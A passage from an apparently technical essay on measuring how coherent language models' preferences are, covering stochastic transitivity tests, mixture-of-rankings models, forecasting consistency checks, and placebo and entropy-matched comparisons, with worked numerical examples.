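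The same approach could work for language models, but it needs a second score alongside the cycle rate. Errors always push the cycle rate towards 25%, so the second score should be one that noise improves. One candidate is Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity index, which measures whether a model treats two labels for the same portfolio equally. Noise improves this score by hiding a bias towards one label. If stronger models had fewer cycles but worse reflexivity, lower noise would be the natural explanation. The existing results slightly support this, since GPT-4o showed a stronger label bias than Llama-3.1-8B. But two models are far too few to establish a trend, and strong models might also have larger label biases for other reasons.

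A second group of economists measured consistency directly. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether people's choices could come from maximising a utility function. According to their 2013 working paper, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions, dividing points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange. A random draw with equal odds decided which account would count. The researchers then checked the choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone whose choices show that they prefer one allocation to another must not pick the second when the first was available for less.

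The consistency score is the largest fraction $e$ such that shrinking every budget to that fraction removes all the violations, so a score of 1 is perfect. In an earlier draft, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) report an average score of 0.881, so participants wasted up to 12% of their earnings on average by choosing inconsistently. People with little education wasted up to 2.6 percentage points more than people with a lot.

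Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability and do not conclude that educated people have more coherent values. Their test sets no standard for what a person should want, and they note that people can pass it by following a simple rule that doesn't reflect their real preferences. For example, someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts is perfectly consistent, and so is the model that always picks the longer text.

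"Who Is (More) Rational?" found that people whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19% more household wealth, even after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. The consistency score therefore contains information that education does not. Research on language models seems to lack a similar result, which would show that coherence is more than benchmark performance, though it could still be a kind of ability.

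*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on using axioms of rational choice to evaluate models, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 took the economists' test of consistency. It averaged above 0.997 in four kinds of budget task, better than people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards, so near-perfect consistency on such tasks evidently doesn't require much general capability. The tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and a simple rule would be enough to pass. The strength of the correlation between coherence and capability must therefore depend on how hard the choices are.

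### Forecasts, where the answers can be checked

It is hard to compare consistency with accuracy on value questions because they have no answer key, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and checked, for instance, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1. They measured each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores.

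Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended on which consistency rule they checked. For a rule about conditional probabilities, violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Yet MMLU error rates correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best consistency checks predicted accuracy better than MMLU did. They tested a limited selection of forecasters and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

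A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its probabilities to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had been adjusted for. Neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks with no knowledge of the events by answering 50% to every question.

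*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of changing the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system that can search the news. The table shows the change in each measure, and negative values are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums to 1 | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
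| Zero-shot language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Combine ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |

An order violation occurs when, for example, a forecaster gives a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Perfect consistency slightly improved accuracy with one method and reduced it with another. The biggest gain came from a model that Yuan and colleagues trained to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them. Without that reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

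Averaging ten runs is the closest test of the error account, because it reduces random variation without teaching the system anything new. Accuracy and consistency both improved, as that account predicts. But if independent random errors had caused all the contradictions, averaging should have removed at least two thirds of them. It removed fewer, which suggests that many contradictions came from mistakes the system repeated each time it answered a particular question.

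How researchers ask for forecasts also matters. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two similar checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Both checks compared outcomes of a single event, such as several price levels for bitcoin, so the logical relation was probably easier to notice than when each question is asked separately.

Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. Andrews cites a study in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions without targeting them. This makes sense because the true probabilities of related events are consistent with each other, so forecasts that get close enough to them must be nearly consistent too.

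Value questions may have no truth of this kind for models to approach. If larger models' value choices become consistent for a similar reason, the choices must be converging on some other orderly target, such as a ranking of the models' own or a good estimate of what people approve of. Andrews points out that the axioms don't restrict which objective a consistent agent pursues, so coherence alone can't identify the target.

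## Tests of whether one noisy ranking can explain the choices

The idea of a single target assumes that one ranking produces a model's choices and that noise explains any departures from it. Cycle rates are a poor test of this, because noise raises them even when the ranking never changes. Psychologists and economists use another kind of test, which compares the choice probabilities of related pairs. A single ranking limits which combinations of probabilities are possible, even if the answers are very noisy.

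### Conditions on three choice probabilities

Write $P_{ab}$ for the probability that a model chooses a over b. Suppose that $P_{ab}$ and $P_{bc}$ are both at least one half. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, lists three conditions on the remaining pair:

- weak stochastic transitivity: $P_{ac}\ge \tfrac12$
- moderate stochastic transitivity: $P_{ac}\ge \min(P_{ab},P_{bc})$
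- strong stochastic transitivity: $P_{ac}\ge \max(P_{ab},P_{bc})$

The weak condition rules out only cycles among the more likely answers. The strong condition follows if choices become more reliable as the gap in value grows, because the gap between a and c is at least as wide as either of the other two. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, an economics paper on random choice, Si (2026) points out that the strong condition holds whenever each option's utility has independent noise from the same distribution, as in the usual logit and probit models.

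Another condition drops the assumption of a single ranking. A decision maker may have several rankings and use a different one each time. In any one ranking, either one or two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" are true, but never none or all three. For any mixture of rankings, therefore,

$$1\le P_{ab}+P_{bc}+P_{ca}\le 2.$$

This is the mixture condition, also called the general random utility condition. Checking every triple is enough to establish that some mixture of rankings fits the choices when there are up to five options, but longer lists need further checks.

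Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the difference with an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week. Two thirds of the time she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and her choices look circular because she teaches in three different buildings. A second adviser chooses a over b and b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. His choices look more consistent, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because any mixture that matched the first two rates would choose a over c at least 80% of the time.

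| $P_{ab}$, $P_{bc}$, $P_{ac}$ | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.85 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The probabilities 0.84, 0.58 and 0.61 come from an experiment in which people chose between KitKat (a), M&M's (b) and fruit snacks (c). Chocolate may be harder to compare with fruit than with other chocolate, which would make choices between KitKat and fruit snacks more random. But Si shows that the same numbers arise if each person has their own fixed ranking and never makes an error, and 39% of people rank fruit snacks first. The strong condition can therefore fail because of hard comparisons or mixed preferences. Only mixed preferences could explain the first adviser's choices, and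 only hard comparisons could explain the second adviser's.

### Structured violations in seven open models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They made four lists of 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each list. For two lists, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two lists had questions with right answers, about which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and the options were labelled with random letters.

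The researchers ordered the items on each list by their average win rate. For every three items $i$, $j$ and $k$ in that order, they measured how far $p_{ik}$ fell short of the strong condition, and averaged the shortfalls over the set $T$ of all such triples:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big).$$

Sampling error alone makes this deficit positive, so they needed a baseline. They fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so its predictions always satisfy the strong condition. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and computed the deficit for each.

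The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. It was still larger when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt version and each order separately. The table shows the excess over the baseline in these separate analyses, averaged over the models.

| List | Average excess | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.092 |
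| Isotope half-lives (six models) | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| Jokes | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| City populations | 0.023 | 0.0002 | 0.063 |

Structured violations are evidently not limited to values. Isotopes produced more of them than jokes, and cities produced nearly as many as jokes. A researcher who asked only value questions could easily mistake such violations for a fact about the model's values. The smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest excess on all four lists, which suggests that at least some of the violations come from a general weakness at comparing things.

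Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a violation here. For Qwen 3.6 35B, the excess on city populations was statistically significant even though it was only 0.02 percentage points.

Analysing each order separately also doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a model values a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0 logits and adds 2 logits to whichever option comes first. If c appears before a and b, and a before b, the model chooses c over a 73% of the time, a over b 92% and c over b 82%. The strong condition requires at least 92% for c over b, so the model fails even though it has one ranking and equal noise. Pooling the two orders cancels a constant bias, and the pooled answers also failed the test in nearly all cases, so a constant bias can't be the whole explanation. A bias that varies from pair to pair, like the one in the portfolio experiments, could still contribute.

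### One ranking with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the violations under any model with independent and identically distributed noise. They apply this to random utility models in general, including the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit in *Utility Engineering*. Statisticians often define such models with identical noise, as Makur and Singh (2025) do in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. But each option in Mazeika and colleagues' model has its own variance, as the ladder example showed, so the strong condition does not have to hold.

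In a Thurstonian model with independent values, the probability of choosing x over y is

$$P_{xy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an option's mean value, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Let a, b and c have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Then a beats b 99.98% of the time, b beats c 59.9% of the time, and a beats c 69.1% of the time. The strong condition would require a to beat c at least 99.98% of the time, so the shortfall is 31 percentage points. Yet the options have a single ranking by mean value, and the more likely answer on every pair agrees with it. The value of c simply fluctuates so much that every comparison with c is unreliable.

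A twentyfold difference in standard deviations is extreme, but a fourfold difference (0.5, 0.5 and 2) still gives a shortfall of 7 points. Unequal noise is also plausible on these lists, since a model may have learned much about some isotopes and hardly anything about others.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) includes probit models, which have normally distributed noise, among those that always satisfy the moderate condition. The example above satisfies it because 69.1% is more than 59.9%. Violations of the moderate or weak condition would therefore count against the Thurstonian model, unlike violations of the strong condition, which unequal variances can explain.

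Chawla and colleagues give one example of a weak violation. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a large margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. If those are the model's true tendencies, no choice of means and variances could reproduce them. But a list of 50 items contains 19,600 triples, and the table of results doesn't show how common such cycles are. The table covers only the strong condition and an even stricter multiplicative rule. Counting violations of the moderate condition would be a better test of the model that Mazeika and colleagues use.

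The result is also consistent with the high accuracy of the utility models in *Utility Engineering*. Accuracy depends only on which option wins more often. In the example with unequal variances, a utility model could therefore predict the majority answer on every pair despite the 31-point shortfall.

### How many orderings the mixture model finds

Chawla and colleagues have a different explanation. A language model learns from text by millions of authors and from feedback by many raters, so its answers may combine several value systems, each of them consistent. To test this, they fitted a model in which every answer comes from one of up to five orderings. Ordering $k$ has probability $\pi_k$ and chooses item $i$ over item $j$ with probability

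$$p^{(k)}_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}),$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers that are coin tosses. They summarise the weights by the exponential of their entropy, which gives an effective number of orderings between 1 and 5.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
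|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

The number of orderings has no simple relation to capability. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, has fewer orderings on moral dilemmas (one versus about two) but more on jokes (about three versus one). A single ordering also doesn't show that a model knows the subject. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives get confused in several ways, while models without that knowledge use one uninformative ordering.

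Violations can also remain when a model has a single ordering. OLMo 3 7B has one ordering on half-lives, but its excess deficit there, 0.077, is the largest of any model on that list. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering on moral dilemmas and an excess deficit of 0.033. If the fit is correct and there is only one ordering in each case, a mixture can't explain these violations, but unequal noise or pairs that are unusually hard to compare could.

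When the fit finds several orderings, they may differ in only a few places. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver ranks third among the 50 cities in two orderings, which together have 41% of the weight, and 41st in the dominant ordering. If the orderings agreed on every other city, the mixture would amount to one ranking in which only Denver's position was very uncertain. Chawla and colleagues describe the factual results as structured confusion about particular items, and apply the idea of several value systems only to the moral dilemmas and jokes.

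Human answers to the same moral dilemmas gave an effective count of 2.6. An ordering that favors children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, and one that favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, had 26%. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first of these, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The model is less divided than the human data, but that is an easy standard to meet, because the human data pool the answers of many people who disagree.

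The best evidence for the mixture model comes from predicting choices left out of the fit. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, and in most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though the fit had found several orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities. Extra orderings that don't improve prediction may just be fitting noise.

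The single orderings in this comparison also had equal noise for every item. Comparing the five orderings with a Thurstonian model that has a separate variance for each item would be a more demanding test. That model needs 100 numbers for a list of 50 items, while five orderings need more than 250. If it predicted the held-out pairs as well as the five orderings did, unequal noise would be the simpler explanation.

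The exact counts are uncertain as well. In tests on simulated data, the fitting procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, so DeepSeek's count of 4.9 is in the range where the procedure is least reliable. It also failed when most answers were coin tosses, so a very noisy model could have several orderings that the procedure can't find.

### Moral choices read from the first token

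The usual tests of transitivity take it as the null hypothesis, according to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). When researchers estimate choice probabilities from samples, noisy answers may therefore pass only because there are too few of them to reject transitivity.

Wasson and colleagues avoided this in their study of moral choices, because they read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Each of their five models, run without reasoning, produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two presentation orders. Besides the two single-ranking tests already described, the researchers checked whether a mixture of rankings could explain each set:

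| Condition | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Weak: one ranking matches the more likely answer on every pair | 36 |
| High certainty: one ranking matches every pair with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| Mixture: some combination of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 |

Checking triples isn't enough to test the mixture condition when there are seven moral principles to rank. Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 possible rankings and used a computer to search for weights on those rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

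In the detailed results, all 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the weak test. None had the first adviser's pattern, in which the choices form a cycle but a mixture of rankings explains them. So in this study, a mixture of rankings never explained a set that a single ranking couldn't describe.

The low pass rate on the mixture test doesn't necessarily mean that the choices were very disorderly. For three options ranked a, b, c, the upper limit in the mixture condition is the same as

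$$1-P_{ac}\le(1-P_{ab})+(1-P_{bc}).$$

The error rate on the pair a and c can't exceed the sum of the other two error rates. Suppose a model chooses a over b and b over c 99.9% of the time, and a over c 99% of the time. It fails because its 1% error rate on a and c exceeds the other two rates' sum of 0.2%, though few people would call it incoherent. One of Llama 4's sets passed the high-certainty test but failed the mixture test. The study reports whether each set passed but not how far it missed, so some of the 47 failures could be as slight as the one in this example.

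Output entropy affects the tests differently. The table shows what happens if one raises the temperature and leaves everything else about the model alone.

| Test | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|
| Weak | None |
| Strong | None on whether a triple passes, but the size of the shortfall changes |
| High certainty | Harder to pass |
| Mixture | Generally easier to pass |

Temperature divides the log-odds, so changing it doesn't affect which answer is more likely or which of several probabilities is largest. The weak and strong conditions depend only on these, so temperature can't change whether a model passes them. The mixture condition depends on the sizes of the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 fail it, but doubling the temperature turns them into 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, which pass. Even a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A passes if it makes each of those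 choices only 65% of the time.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses the mixture condition to test whether people with damage to part of the frontal lobe have transitive preferences. Less stable choices satisfy the condition more easily, so passing is weaker evidence of transitivity for these patients than for people who choose more consistently.

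Temperature also affects the deficit that Chawla and colleagues measured. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 miss the strong condition by 0.4. At half the temperature they become 0.84, 0.84 and 0.16, and the deficit grows to 0.69. Models with different entropy can therefore have different deficits even if their preferences are equally disorderly. The weak test avoids this problem when the probabilities come directly from the model, so the 36 out of 60 is the most useful of the three figures for comparing rankings without the effect of noise.

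### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and mixture tests. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 sets had passed it separately. No model passed the high-certainty test, and Llama 4 still failed all three.

Two circular sets of choices can average to an orderly one:

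| | $P_{ab}$ | $P_{bc}$ | $P_{ac}$ | More likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | b beats a, c beats b, a beats c |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | a beats b, b beats c, a beats c |

Both sets fail every test, but their average passes the weak, strong and mixture tests and gives the ranking a, b, c, which describes neither set.

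Averaging makes the mixture test in particular easier to pass. If two sets of choices each come from a mixture of rankings, their average does too, so averaging never makes passing sets fail, though it can make a failing set pass. It also pulls probabilities towards 50-50, where the condition is easy to satisfy. The same effect occurs in studies of people. Regenwetter and colleagues found that 95 of 107 data sets pooled across participants satisfied the condition outright. The 13 out of 60 for language models comes from unpooled probabilities, so the two pass rates aren't comparable.

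Averaging choice probabilities can help or hurt performance on the weak test. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second is 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each set fits a single ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle because A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time.

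Wasson and colleagues call the structure in the averaged data illusory, which seems right for the mixture test but too strong for the weak test. If the 12 sets had nothing in common, their average would favour an arbitrary side of each pair and would hardly ever fit a ranking. Four passes out of five, with very similar rankings, must reflect a tendency shared by many of the sets. The averaged ranking describes that tendency, though not necessarily how a model chooses in any particular set. Wasson and colleagues also say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but in their own results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

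The models may simply have recognised which acts people consider worse, so their shared tendency need not concern moral principles. The vignettes came with ratings of how wrong people find them. Averaged over the six levels, physical harm has the highest rating, followed by violations of sanctity, while authority and loyalty have the lowest. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same two principles at the top and the same two at the bottom.

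The 12 sets also differ in presentation order and severity, which need separate treatment. Position bias clearly needs some correction, such as averaging over the two presentation orders, because Grok ranked physical harm first in one set and second to last when the same pairs appeared in reverse order. Averaging over severity combines answers to different questions, since a model could reasonably rank a severe betrayal above a mild injury and a mild betrayal below a severe injury. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both at once, so their result doesn't show which average produced the ordering. They published the probabilities, so anyone could average only over presentation order and count how many of the resulting 30 sets fit a single ranking.

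## Placebo comparisons and entropy-matched comparisons

Two controls could show how much of the trend in coherence with model size comes from comprehension and answer noise, and how much from the ranking behind the choices. Placebo comparisons are forced choices with no values at stake, so any improvement on them must come from something other than values. Entropy-matched comparisons make the models' answers equally random before comparing their coherence.

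### Running a placebo comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose models that range from about a billion parameters to the most capable available, and a list of value options such as the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.
2. Write placebo options of about the same length, and present them in the same format, with two labelled options and a one-letter answer.
3. Put the same number of pairs from each list to every model, in both orders and with equally many samples.
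4. Fit utilities to both sets of answers, and compare how much each score changes between the weaker and the stronger models.

The pairs in step 3 should be a fixed random selection. Mazeika and colleagues choose many of their pairs adaptively, so different models answer different questions, and some may get more near-ties than others.

Factual placebos are the easiest to write, because any measurable quantity gives a correct ranking. Their drawback is that factual knowledge grows with capability. A small model may be unable to estimate the population of Louisville, while a large one may have memorised the census figure.

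Rule-based placebos avoid this by putting everything the model needs into the prompt. The model might have to say which of two sentences has more words, or apply a stated ranking to new cases. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions of the second kind. Accuracy on them falls as problem size grows from 10 to 30, so a researcher could adjust the difficulty by changing the size. The benchmark also includes 60 comparisons between bundles that the stated preferences leave unranked. Two models tested at more than one temperature never declined to choose. They used a lexicographic rule, which orders options the way a dictionary orders words and never produces a cycle. Models can evidently make orderly choices even when they have no fact or value to base them on.

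A researcher could also keep the value options and change only the question. For example, the researcher could show the model "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and ask which event affects more people. The model would need to understand the same two texts as in the value question, which controls for length and much of the reading difficulty.

### What equal and unequal rises would mean

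If the weakest model's answers formed cycles in 9% of triples on both lists, and the strongest model's in 1% on both, better comprehension and less noise would be enough to explain the whole improvement. Coherent values could still have developed at the same pace, but the trend would no longer be evidence for them.

If the value rate fell to 1% and the placebo rate only to 5%, something specific to value questions must have improved. The cause could be a ranking of the models' own, better knowledge of what people approve of, or tuning concentrated on value topics. If the placebo rate fell further than the value rate, the models' value choices would have some source of inconsistency that general competence doesn't remove, such as conflicting considerations.

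These readings depend on both lists starting from the same score. Suppose the value rate falls from 9% to 1% while the placebo rate falls from 16% to 4%. The placebo rate has fallen more in percentage points (12 against 8), but the value rate has fallen by a larger factor (nine against four). Which list improved more depends on whether we compare differences or ratios.

One solution is to select placebo pairs on which the weakest model does as badly as it does on the value pairs, and then see how the stronger models do on them. The researcher should select the pairs with one set of answers and score them with another. Otherwise, pairs that looked hard by chance will seem to get easier.

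### Why matching difficulty is hard

A pair can be difficult because the text is hard to understand or because the two options are close. Census data shows how far apart two cities are in population, but the only estimate of the gap in value between a horse and a carbon tax comes from the model's own choices, which the researcher is trying to explain. Selecting placebo pairs that each model answers as decisively as its value pairs would also defeat the purpose of the comparison, because it would force the noise in both sets of pairs to change together.

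Accuracy is a poor guide to difficulty too, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o makes the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's phrasing or language. They also found that its results were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, so even a good match may hold for only one way of asking.

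A match can also fail as models improve. Two lists that are equally hard for a small model may differ in difficulty for a large one that has learned the facts on one of them. Using several kinds of placebo would help. If placebos about sentence lengths, city populations and "which affects more people" all showed about the same rise, the result would depend less on any one match.

Chawla and colleagues came closest to this design by running cities and isotopes through the same protocol as jokes and moral dilemmas. They limited near-ties among the cities by skipping any city whose population was within 3,000 of the last one selected. They didn't compare trends with capability, but their figures allow a rough comparison within two model families. From Gemma 3 12B to the newer Gemma 4 31B, the excess of structured violations fell by 62% on moral dilemmas, 59% on jokes, 54% on city populations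 and 26% on half-lives. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, it nearly disappeared on city populations but more than doubled on moral dilemmas. So the moral choices improved about as much as the easier factual ones in one family and got worse in the other. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern, and answer noise also affects this measure.

A full study would need some weak models, because recent ones leave little room for improvement. Across the seven models and four topics that Zhou and Ackerman tested, utility model accuracy was never below 88.9% and reached 100% in one case.

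### The entropy-matching procedure

Placebos show how competence affects other questions. Entropy matching adjusts the noise on the value questions themselves. Let $\ell_i$ be a model's log-odds of answering A rather than B to prompt $i$. At temperature $T$ the model answers A with probability $\sigma(\ell_i/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its average output entropy over $N$ prompts is

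$$\bar H(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h\big(\sigma(\ell_i/T)\big),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The procedure is then:

1. Put the same pairs to every model, in both orders, and record the log-odds.
2. Choose a target entropy, such as 0.5 bits.
3. For each model, find the temperature at which $\bar H(T)$ equals the target.
4. Simulate the same number of answers per prompt for every model, each at its own temperature.
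5. Compute the cycle rate and held-out utility fit from the simulated answers, and repeat with other targets.

Step 3 needs only a simple search for the right temperature, because *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the entropy of a single-token answer never falls as the temperature rises. The paper also shows that, of all the distributions with the required entropy, the one produced by changing the temperature is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so matching changes the distribution of answers to a prompt no more than necessary.

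In step 4, the temperature should apply only to the gap between A and B. Raising the model's temperature would also make every other token more likely. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each lie 20 logits below the model's preferred letter. At temperature 1, they together have about 0.02% of the probability, but at temperature 3 they have about 99%, and the model would hardly ever answer the question.

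For example, suppose two models both rank three options in the order a, b, c. The log-odds for a over b, b over c and a over c are 1, 1 and 2 for the first model, and 3, 3 and 6 for the second, sharper model. The table adds a third model that is as decisive as the sharper one but prefers c to a, which makes its preferences circular.

| | Noisy model | Sharp model | Circular model |
|---|---|---|---|
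| Log-odds | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, −6 |
| Average entropy | 0.74 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Cycle rate, one answer per pair | 12.7% | 0.45% | 90.5% |
| Temperature that gives 0.74 bits | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cycle rate after matching | 12.7% | 12.7% | 47.9% |

Before matching, the noisy model's cycle rate is 28 times the sharp model's. Dividing the sharp model's log-odds by 3 removes the difference and lowers the best possible accuracy on single answers from 96.8% to 78.1%, the same as the noisy model's. The circular model still has far more cycles than the other two, because entropy depends on how strong a preference is, not on which option it favours. If small models were more like the circular model than the noisy one, matching would leave a large gap between them and the large models.

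Models with the same average entropy can still have different cycle rates purely because their options are spaced differently. At an average of 0.5 bits, a model with log-odds of 1.65, 1.65 and 3.3 has a cycle rate of 5.0%. The rate is 4.0% for a model with log-odds of 0, 3.13 and 3.13, which is indifferent between a and b but clearly prefers both to c. A researcher can allow for this by simulating the cycles that each model's fitted utilities would produce at the matched temperature, and counting only the cycles beyond that number as disorder.

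### Close relatives of the method

No published study appears to have compared the coherence of different models' preferences after matching their entropy. The nearest is the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, whose transitivity index is unaffected by temperature. They first remove position bias by combining the log-odds from the two presentations of each pair:

$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left[\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right],$$

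where $\Delta u$ is the log-odds of A over B, and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the same quantity after the options swap labels. They then use only the sign of $\Delta z$.

In the open-weight models, one percentage point of expected return was worth anywhere from 0.039 logits (Llama-3.1-8B) to 1.482 logits (Gemma 4 31B), a 38-fold range. If three portfolios were each worth five points more than the next, and the models followed their fitted utilities, single answers would form cycles in 24% of triples for Llama and in fewer than one in a million for Gemma. Yet Llama's transitivity index was 99.4% and Gemma's 96.8%. Someone who counted cycles in single answers would have concluded that Gemma was vastly more coherent, when the order of its preferences was if anything slightly less consistent. (The lowest index among all 12 models was 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose probabilities Buchanan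 and Foster had to estimate from samples.)

These results show that sharpness and transitivity can vary separately, at least for options with two numbers each.

Researchers have also matched entropy to compare a model's text with its training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to reach the entropy of the data, and that the resulting text still matched the data poorly on other measures. Reporting that two sources have the same entropy is therefore not enough, because their outputs can still differ in other ways.

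### How temperature affects averaged choices

Temperature never changes which answer to a single prompt is more likely, and it doesn't change which option wins on average over two presentation orders either. Suppose the log-odds for option x are $a$ in one order and $b$ in the other. Option x wins on average if

$$\sigma(a/T)+\sigma(b/T)>1.$$

Since $1-\sigma(b/T)=\sigma(-b/T)$, this is the same as $a>-b$, or $a+b>0$. The temperature has dropped out.

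Temperature 0 is an exception. If $a=3$ and $b=-1$, the model chooses x 61% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always chooses x in one order and never in the other, which is an exact tie. Low temperatures come close to this: at 0.25, x still has a true lead of 50.9% to 49.1%, but ten samples in each order would produce a 10–10 tie 83% of the time. It is therefore safer to add noise to sharp models than to sharpen noisy ones.

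When a question is asked in three wordings, changing the temperature can reverse the majority answer. Suppose the log-odds for x are 5 under one wording and −1 under each of the other two.

| Temperature | Wording 1 | Wordings 2 and 3 | Average choice of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 11.9% | 41.3% |

The model almost always chooses x under the first wording, so a lower temperature can hardly increase that share, but it can still reduce the share under the other two. Below a temperature of about 0.92, the model chooses the other option more often across the three wordings combined. Such reversals can create or remove cycles even though each wording still favours the same option. This matters for studies like Chawla and colleagues', which pool eight combinations of wording and order.

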